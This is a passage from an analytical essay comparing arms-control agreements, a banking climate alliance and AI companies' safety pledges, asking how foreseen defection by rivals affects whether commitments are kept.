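| 27 August 2025 | The alliance starts a vote on ending its membership structure |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes |

Political pressure explains the first departures better than one of Granovetter's cascades, in which each departure brings others past their thresholds, though the sequence as a whole looks like one. The six American banks that left within about a month of one another were the same six that had received the attorneys general's demands in 2022. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025), and the election made that threat more serious. Keeping the promise had become riskier for these banks, and it would have even if each had been certain that the others would stay.

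The later exits are harder to explain by pressure alone. When Barclays left in August, the reason it gave was that most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans. Each exit also left the remaining members more exposed to political attack, which could have led to more exits even if nobody doubted that the others were keeping their climate promises.

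Banks with little American business would be a better test, since a cascade should have reached them too, while American pressure mostly should not have. HSBC, Barclays and UBS have large operations in the United States, so either could explain their exits. More than 100 banks were still members when the final vote began, which suggests that the cascade was not very strong outside the group most exposed to American politics. The remaining banks then voted to end the alliance in its existing form, perhaps because it was worth little without the largest lenders.

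A similar alliance of asset managers stopped sooner, suspending its activities in January 2025 shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025). Here too the cause is unclear, because Texas and ten other states had sued BlackRock over its climate policies two months earlier. In October 2025 the alliance dropped its requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

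The banks' promise may have changed little even before the exits began. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied bank lending in 19 European countries. The banks that made climate commitments tended to be the largest and those that already lent most to polluting industries, another case of selection. After committing, they did not cut lending to the industries they targeted any more than other banks did, and the economists could rule out a difference of more than 2.6%. Most of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets. Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target within three months of leaving, and HSBC had postponed part of its target five months before it left.

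## What arms-control agreements show about foreseen defection

A bank could leave its climate alliance with a press release and little risk, but a government that limits its weapons may lose a war if another government cheats or leaves. Many governments have signed such limits even though they expected somebody to cheat or leave eventually. Backward induction suggests that they should have stopped complying as soon as they saw the end coming, but they seldom did, and more often kept to the limits while preparing for them to end.

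### An unwritten pause in nuclear testing

In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, this put Washington under great political pressure. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

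In the seven weeks before the talks, the United States ran 37 tests in Nevada and the Soviet Union tested intensively in the Arctic. The Soviet tests continued for a few days after the talks began, and Eisenhower complained publicly. The terms of his offer allowed him to resume American tests, but he didn't, and the Soviet tests stopped.

Nobody signed an agreement, and no inspectors visited the test sites. Foreign detectors could pick up an explosion in the air but might miss a small one underground. In August 1959, the United States extended its promise not to test until 31 December. The Soviet Union replied that it would not test until somebody else did. Time magazine pointed out that this left Washington to choose between waiting and taking the blame for going first. New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, wanted to resume testing and argued in Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* that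 the country could not risk falling behind.

At the end of December, Eisenhower let the promise lapse. He declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would announce any new tests first. Each side now knew that the other might resume at any time, yet neither exploded a nuclear weapon for another 20 months.

In July 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume testing in the autumn. His government announced the decision on 31 August and exploded the first device the next day. It tested more than 50 in about two months, including the most powerful bomb in history. The United States, which was less ready, began testing underground two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion*.

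Khrushchev resumed testing partly for reasons that had little to do with doubt about the Americans. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall two weeks earlier, and he wanted to look strong. He may also have expected President Kennedy, whose military chiefs wanted new tests, to resume before long. The episode is better evidence that an uninspected pause gives an advantage to whoever prepares in secret than that doubt alone will end a pause. Kennedy drew the first conclusion in March 1962, when he promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

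To verify a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They resolved the dispute in 1963 by leaving underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty bans tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries can detect them from a distance. Neither superpower tested in those places again, but both continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

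### Battleships with an expiry date

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships, mainly battleships, that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could have. Japan could have 3 tons for every 5 allowed to Britain or the United States. Any of the five countries could end the treaty for all of them on 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice.

A second treaty, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, followed in London in 1930. It extended a ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy, and limited smaller warships. France and Italy didn't accept the limits on smaller warships, so the others added an "escalator clause". If a country thought an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security, it could exceed its own limit, and the other parties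 could raise theirs in proportion.

This was an early competitor clause, but more exact than OpenAI's, because a government had to state how much tonnage it would add. The limits could therefore be loosened by a known amount instead of collapsing. Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers. Japan then used it to keep 15,000 tons of old submarines, according to *Japanese Navy*, a January 1937 newspaper report in Papers Past.

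Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. It wanted to abolish the treaty's ratio, and said in its note, published by the U.S. Department of State, that it had hoped all the powers would give notice together. *The Times* of London wrote that everyone had foreseen the event, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, expressed "genuine regret" but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew (*Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*).

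The parties therefore knew two years ahead when the limits would end. Japan's naval staff had already asked for designs for a giant battleship, the future *Yamato*, and Japanese shipyards began support ships that they could later convert into aircraft carriers. Even so, Britain, the United States and Japan all waited until the treaty expired before they started building new battleships. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937, the first day after the expiry. France, however, laid down a battleship in October 1935 that would take it over its allowance, a few months after Britain had agreed to let Germany rebuild its fleet.

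Waiting was fairly safe. A battleship took about four years to build, so a country gained little by starting a few months early, and foreign governments had a good chance of noticing the work. The U.S. Naval Institute says that American and British leaders were calm when Japan walked out of new talks in January 1936 because they thought they would win a naval race. A company confident it can catch up has a similar reason not to defect first.

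Britain, France and the United States signed another treaty that March (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). They agreed to exchange information about their shipbuilding and to limit battleships to 14-inch guns, or 16-inch guns if Japan refused to join. The United States designed its next battleships to take either size and switched to the larger when Japan refused. Britain couldn't wait for Japan's answer without delaying its ships, so it kept the smaller guns. The conditional promise was therefore less of a disadvantage for a country that could prepare for both outcomes.

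### A ban without inspectors

The United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons in November 1969 and then destroyed its stockpile. Britain proposed a treaty banning them worldwide. Its draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Governments signed the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972.

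The Soviet Union was greatly expanding its own programme at the time, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* explains. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

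Doubt may have contributed to this. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that American intelligence had spread false stories about a secret American programme. They think these stories led Soviet officials to make more anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). If so, the officials were acting like players in a stag hunt who wrongly believed that the other player had already defected. The convention gave them no reliable way to check this belief.

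However, a government that wanted a secret advantage would have cheated even if it had trusted the Americans completely. The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, and the people who ran it had laboratories, budgets and careers to protect. False stories explain an increase in anthrax production better than they explain the whole programme.

The United States publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 and formally accused the Soviet Union of a breach a few years later, but it didn't rebuild its biological arsenal. President Nixon had given the weapons up because he thought they had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. American restraint did not depend on Soviet restraint, so doubts about Soviet compliance did not weaken it.

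### Inspection, then withdrawal

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed far more intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

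The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. Russia probably began developing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, a few years later. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing the missile in breach of the treaty, which Russia denied. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) explain that the United States withdrew in 2019 partly because of the 9M729. They add that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had used the missile there.

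The departure of inspectors only partly explains why the treaty failed. By 2019, China had built a large force of missiles that the treaty would have banned if China had been a party, and American officials wanted similar weapons in Asia. Some of these officials would probably have wanted to leave even if Russia had complied. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended, so it too had prepared for the treaty's end.

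New START, the last treaty to limit long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it could last no longer than 15 years. The two countries carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

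Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to keep to the limits. The United States could no longer be sure that Russia was doing so. Kristensen and colleagues report that the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the warhead limit in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. The suspension therefore reduced American confidence in Russia's compliance much more than it visibly reduced compliance.

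### After New START

By 2025, both governments knew that New START would soon expire. That September, President Vladimir Putin proposed that they keep to its main limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had still not replied formally when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Russia had stopped carrying out the old one in 2023 and that the United States would have been binding itself alone. Schneider (2026) quotes this argument in *No Extension of the New START Treaty* and agrees with the decision not to extend the limits.

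Besides doubting Russia, American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. Full Russian compliance would not have resolved either objection.

The military had made plans too. In June 2025, the general in charge of American bombers and land-based missiles said his forces were ready to add capacity if ordered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. To comply with New START, the navy had sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic-missile submarines. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* explains that Russia had long worried the navy could unseal them.

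Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. By then the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). This didn't necessarily take the United States over the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had reported 662 in March 2023, so if nothing else had changed, it could have filled the reopened tubes on nine submarines and stayed below the limit.

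Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia appeared to be keeping its word in the spring of 2026. It may have had little desire to do otherwise. The analyst Pavel Podvig says that the war has left Russia short of cash and not particularly interested in a build-up (Michigan Public, 2026). Mamrov (2026) reports that in July a Russian diplomat accused the United States of being ready to use its reserve capacity, but acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads.

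Six months after the expiry, there was no dialogue between the two governments, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported. Negotiations had still not begun when the association published *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) in December.

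For now, the main restraint is a conditional Russian promise, with no inspectors to check whether either side meets the condition. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't count the warheads inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that planning for the worst case could drive both countries to expand. A mistaken estimate could then end the promise, even if both governments were still within the old limits.

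### Leaving the landmine treaty by the rules

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland openly left the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, because they feared Russia, a neighbour that had never joined it. They gave formal notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They wanted the option of mining their borders if Russia attacked.

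Doubts about other members did not cause these withdrawals, since none of the five feared that France or Germany would lay mines. Similarly, if a powerful developer refused to sign an AI pledge, the signatories might leave even if they trusted one another completely.

The convention's exit rule may also have affected the timing. A country must wait six months after giving notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A country that expects an invasion therefore has to leave in peacetime. The rule prevents members from dropping the promise when they most want to, but it also gives members that fear an invasion a reason to leave early.

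### How long, how much and how closely

Political scientists have studied how governments design agreements when they foresee defection. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) separates the problem of agreeing on terms from that of enforcing them. When governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier because a government that cheats has more to lose, as in the δ formula. But the terms also matter more, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

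Suppose two states could sign a deal today that gives each 3 points a year instead of 1. One of them refuses for a year, hoping for terms worth an extra point a year. It loses 2 points by waiting. If it succeeds, the extra points are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. That is about 3.2 points when δ is 0.76 and 19 points when δ is 0.95. If failure means accepting the original deal a year late, holding out is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 63% at the lower δ, but only 11% at the higher one.

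By this reasoning, a quick, easy agreement may be a bad sign, because governments bargain less hard over terms they don't expect to bind them. The Shenzhen declaration fits this description. Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

A limited term can make a treaty easier to negotiate. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of treaties and found that governments were more likely to choose a fixed duration when they were unsure who would benefit in future. Her earlier work on flexible agreements discusses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Some countries without nuclear weapons refused to renounce them permanently, so the treaty provided for a conference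 after 25 years to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the members made it permanent.

If the parties to an agreement may renew it, good conduct before the expiry date can still earn cooperation afterward, so the date need not act like the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The naval limits had no certain end until Japan gave notice and made clear that it would not accept the ratio again.

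Good compliance can also mean that a promise required very little, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states usually obey treaties even when nobody punishes breaches, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than clear rules and help with carrying them out. Downs and his colleagues replied that many treaties ask states to do little that they wouldn't have done anyway, and that agreements that require more create a greater temptation to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

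New START was shallow for Russia in this sense. On the day it took effect, Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, already below both limits. The United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers and had to reduce that number. The INF Treaty was much deeper, since both countries gave up a whole class of working missiles. That treaty fits the argument reasonably well because its inspections were unusually strict, though neither country had an outside enforcer. If AI companies kept a promise to publish a document, that would be like Russia's compliance with New START, and would be little evidence of whether they would shelve a valuable model.

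*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains why governments often can't accept extensive inspection, even when deep promises need checking. An inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also learn where a country's weapons are, how they work or how to destroy them. A deal is possible only if inspection reveals enough to reassure the other side without making the inspected country too vulnerable. The paper's main example is Iraq in the 1990s, whose government feared that its enemies would use information from weapons inspections to attack it.

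New START's negotiators partly solved the problem of inspections revealing secrets by letting inspectors count the warheads on a missile while the host country kept them covered to hide their design. AI companies would need similar protection during checks on their computing, because an inspector who could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could take the whole product.

### How long restraint lasted after the warning

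The time between the first clear warning of defection and the end of restraint is a rough measure of how quickly foreseen defection undermines an agreement. The dates are partly a matter of judgement, because governments usually suspect defection before they say so publicly.

| Restraint | Warning | What happened next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet test pause | US declares itself free to test, December 1959 | Soviet Union tests, September 1961 | 20 months |
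| Limits on capital ships | Japan gives notice, December 1934 | Limits expire, December 1936, after a French breach in 1935 | 2 years |
| US ban on its own biological weapons | US raises suspicions about Sverdlovsk, 1980 | US does not rebuild its arsenal | Still holding |
| US compliance with the INF Treaty | US accuses Russia, 2014 | US leaves, August 2019 | 5 years |
| New START's main limits | Russia suspends participation, February 2023 | Both sides stay at or near the limits until expiry, February 2026 | 3 years |
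| Landmine ban in five countries | Russia invades Ukraine, February 2022 | Withdrawals begin to take effect, December 2025 | Almost 4 years |

Restraint did not unravel at once in any of these cases, although it would in the ten-round game. The table leaves out Soviet biological weapons because the Soviet Union never held back from developing them. This was the clearest breach, and it happened under the agreement that made cheating easiest to hide.

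The table probably understates the harm that doubt does, because it includes only agreements that governments were willing to make. If two rivals expect each other to cheat, they may never sign anything, so there is no collapse for the table to record. Coe and Vaynman point out that arms control is rare, which suggests that this happens often.

### Why AI may be less forgiving

Nuclear powers can tolerate some cheating because a country with 1,500 deployed warheads can still retaliate if its rival secretly adds a hundred. An AI company that thinks a small lead could become decisive has no similar protection, so it needs more confidence that its rivals will comply. In the earlier game with six companies, a company had to be two-thirds sure that the other five would all hold back before it would do the same. That threshold would fall to one-third if a company that held back while another raced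 got 1.5 points instead of nothing.

Breaking an arms agreement can also be slow. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could arm its bombers within days, but would need months to load all the extra warheads onto its submarines and several years for its land-based missiles. Rivals would have time to notice and respond. But an AI company that has already trained and shelved a model could release it within hours. The company might sincerely intend to hold the model back, but its rivals would get almost no warning if it changed its mind.

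Podvig explains Russian restraint by a lack of money, but a lack of money would push a struggling AI company towards release, because an extra model can earn revenue while extra missiles only cost money. However, an unsafe model could harm its own developer in normal use, whereas a missile in a silo mostly threatens other people. The company therefore has a reason for restraint that does not depend on trusting its rivals, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons.

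AI companies could also limit their promises to what others can see, as the negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did. Rivals and the public can tell when a company releases a model, so a pledge about releases is easier to check than one about training. But the superpowers moved their tests underground after the treaty, and companies that had promised only to hold back releases could similarly keep building more dangerous models for their own use.

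## How far AI companies have kept their pledges

Outsiders who check whether AI companies keep their safety promises must rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. On that evidence, companies do better at promises that are easy to keep and verify than at those that are demanding or carried out in secret, although many have failed even to publish a document they had promised. Few of the known lapses are clearly connected to doubts about whether rivals would keep their pledges.

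### The White House commitments

The most detailed audit covers the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues drew 30 indicators from the text, such as letting only relevant staff access a model's weights. For each indicator, two researchers separately examined what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents, rather than news reports or leaks, showed that it had done what it promised.

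OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), compared with an average of 53%. Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 4 points. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three requirements for this, and no company met all three.

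A company may have scored zero because it disclosed nothing, rather than because it broke its pledge, especially on security, where describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also point out that the security commitment is a poor fit for signatories that largely don't develop models. Scoring was more lenient on watermarking, the labelling of AI-made sound and images, because companies without models that generate either got full marks.

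A point does not prove compliance either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers used the same rubric but disagreed on 117 of their 480 decisions, about a quarter, mainly because the commitments were vague and the companies' documents varied in detail. A company's rivals may also disagree about whether it has kept its commitments.

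The results for individual promises vary enormously:

| Promise | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of its models | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
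| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The promises at the top of the table cost little to keep, and reporting what a model can do is also good advertising. But these promises are also public by nature, while an insider-threat programme is expensive and a security team would rather not describe it. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to cost and how much to secrecy. Educating the public, in the last row, fits neither explanation, because it is not especially expensive and companies have no reason to hide it. Perhaps nobody was pressing them to do it.

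The results for watermarking suggest that companies will keep a promise that takes some engineering work. The eight signatories that make audio or visual models scored an average of 83.9% on this commitment, higher than for any other. Six of the eight help run the coalition that develops the industry's labelling standard, so they shared an idea of what keeping the promise meant.

The audit can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. This selection problem also complicates studies of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

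### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline for publishing something. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each signatory agreed to release a safety framework, including the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, before the next summit in France. That summit began in Paris on 10 February 2025.

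Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Wildeford, who was in Paris, reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had released theirs around the time of the summit. The table shows where all twenty signatories stood ten months later, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published before or around the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
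| Framework published by December 2025 at the latest | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Something narrower published | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise finds that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, failed to honour the commitment. Writing a document is one of the easiest things a company can promise, so a failure rate of 40% is high. However, most of the eight were some way behind the leading developers and may have felt little pressure to plan for dangers that their models were unlikely to pose soon.

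Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both just published frameworks. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. These grades are one small organisation's judgement, but the frameworks do contain the kind of vague language it criticised. In its framework, for example, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as this was "commercially practicable".

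### What the frameworks promise

According to METR, all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and a procedure for revising the framework. Only nine, all but those from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Seven describe how the company will draw out a model's full abilities during testing. If testing doesn't do this, a dangerous model could pass.

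*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the same twelve documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 criteria, including whether a company says how much risk it will accept and who can overrule its executives. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve documents would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more using provisions that already exist.

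Some of the strongest provisions come from companies that are not at the frontier. G42 promises yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework, while Google DeepMind, whose models are much more capable, makes no such commitment. A promise to stop at a threshold doesn't constrain a company until one of its models gets close to it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further behind may find ambitious frameworks easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

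Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both revisions weakened some commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version of its framework compared progress with unspecified "historical rates" instead.

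Neither company gave a clear reason. Both may have feared falling behind, and Google DeepMind's new version did allow it to weigh its models' risks against those of competitors. Lawyers may also have wanted softer language, since governments were starting to attach legal duties to these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A company that could be fined for breaking a firm promise has a reason to make a weaker one, whatever it expects its rivals to do.

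These scores measure only what companies wrote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all. Anthropic and G42 have promised outside reviews. Anthropic's version, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, would check whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures had made its models safe. Responsible Care's audits were similarly narrow and produced no clear improvement.

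### Grades over time

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in each of six areas, using public evidence and survey answers gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each company's overall grade is an average of its area grades. The table shows these grades alongside those from the previous edition (December 2025) and each company's record on the Seoul promise.

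| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Published |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Published |
| Meta | D | D+ | Published |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D- | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | D | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | D | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not published |

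Four of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower grade in 2026, and only Meta got a higher one. The lower grades may partly reflect a harder test, because the institute added indicators on harmful incidents and military work. One of the seven reviewers was also new. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

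The overall grades are weak evidence of whether companies keep their word. DeepSeek received a failing grade, but it had not signed the Seoul commitments, so the grade doesn't show that it broke them. The reviewers' more relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels.

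Yet the same four companies, along with xAI, had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Compliance has therefore been mixed. The number of published frameworks grew from one in September 2023 to twelve by the end of 2025, but the leading developers retreated from the promise that could cost them most to keep. Part of the growth is no longer voluntary, because a company that publishes a framework to satisfy a regulator would have to do so even without a pledge.

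### Two disputed promises

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and had still not published a framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. In reply to its failing grade, the company told Axios that the index penalised open models. Anyone can download and adapt Mistral's models, so the company argued that its customers could add whatever safety controls they needed. It also objected to a few companies deciding in private what was safe for everyone.

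This might explain some of Mistral's low marks, but it doesn't explain why the company published no safety framework. Meta had released open models for years and still published one. Risk thresholds arguably matter more for an open model, because its developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. If Mistral has submitted one, it has kept its promise to write a framework but broken its promise to publish it, so rivals still can't tell when it would hold back a model.

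The other dispute concerns xAI's system prompts, the hidden instructions that tell its chatbot, Grok, how to behave. Unauthorised changes to these instructions led Grok to censor political content in February 2025 and to make racially charged statements in May. xAI responded by publishing the prompts and promising to keep them up to date. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that the company had last updated them in December 2025.

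xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the index contains no explanation from the company. If the prompts hadn't changed in those six months, there was nothing to update. Outsiders can't tell, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing them. Still, xAI discloses more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which publish none of the prompts for their deployed models.

xAI made this promise under public pressure, and it is not the only company to have become more open that way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists had revealed how severely it restricted criticism of the company. Publicity can evidently produce a disclosure, but someone has to keep watching if the company is to maintain it.

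### Did doubt about rivals cause the lapses?

None of these audits examined what the companies expected of one another, so none can show that doubt caused a lapse. They do show which promises the companies neglected, and doubt about rivals is a poor explanation for many of those lapses. A company benefits from protecting its model weights even if its rivals don't protect theirs, because a thief could otherwise take its product. xAI is very unlikely to have stopped updating its published prompts for fear that OpenAI would stop, because OpenAI wasn't publishing any.

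The closest competitors had the best records in the White House audit, the opposite of what we would expect if doubt were the main cause of broken pledges. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, and large developers have more staff to write reports. Even so, intense competition didn't prevent these companies from meeting commitments that were mostly easy to keep.

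The leading companies also kept their frameworks when others failed to publish any. By February 2025, several Seoul signatories had visibly missed the deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all still had frameworks in June 2026. The lack of a framework from Mistral or Zhipu gave them no commercial reason to withdraw their own.

Companies seem more likely to have followed one another on military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google cited competition when it dropped its promise. But defence ministries were offering all four companies more business at the same time, which could have led each to reverse its ban regardless of what the others did.

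Anthropic later lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It kept those limits even though other developers were seeking military work and it had good reason to expect that a rival would take its place. Companies therefore do not always give up a costly restriction when they expect rivals to behave differently.

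Doubts about future compliance are most likely to have mattered in the retreat from pause pledges. Pausing alone achieves much less if rivals carry on, and some of the four companies made their new terms depend on what competitors do. However, the pledges were also becoming harder to keep. By early 2026, models were becoming so capable that their developers considered them too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The company restricted the model and released a successor with added safeguards to the public that June.

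As models approach the danger thresholds, companies lose more by pausing and their rivals' restraint matters more, so the timing of the retreat doesn't show which of the two explains it. Companies' statements about changing their pledges are more useful evidence, though they may not give the real reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, and explained the decision at length.

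## Anthropic's pause pledge and clauses that depend on competitors

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that pausing alone might not help, and might even do harm, if less careful companies kept going. Since 2023, its policy had also specified when other developers' behaviour would justify weaker safeguards at Anthropic, and that allowance grew with each major version.

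### From a promise to a set of conditions

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. If models improved faster than safeguards, the company would stop training more capable ones or "delay the deployment of new models" until the safeguards caught up. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

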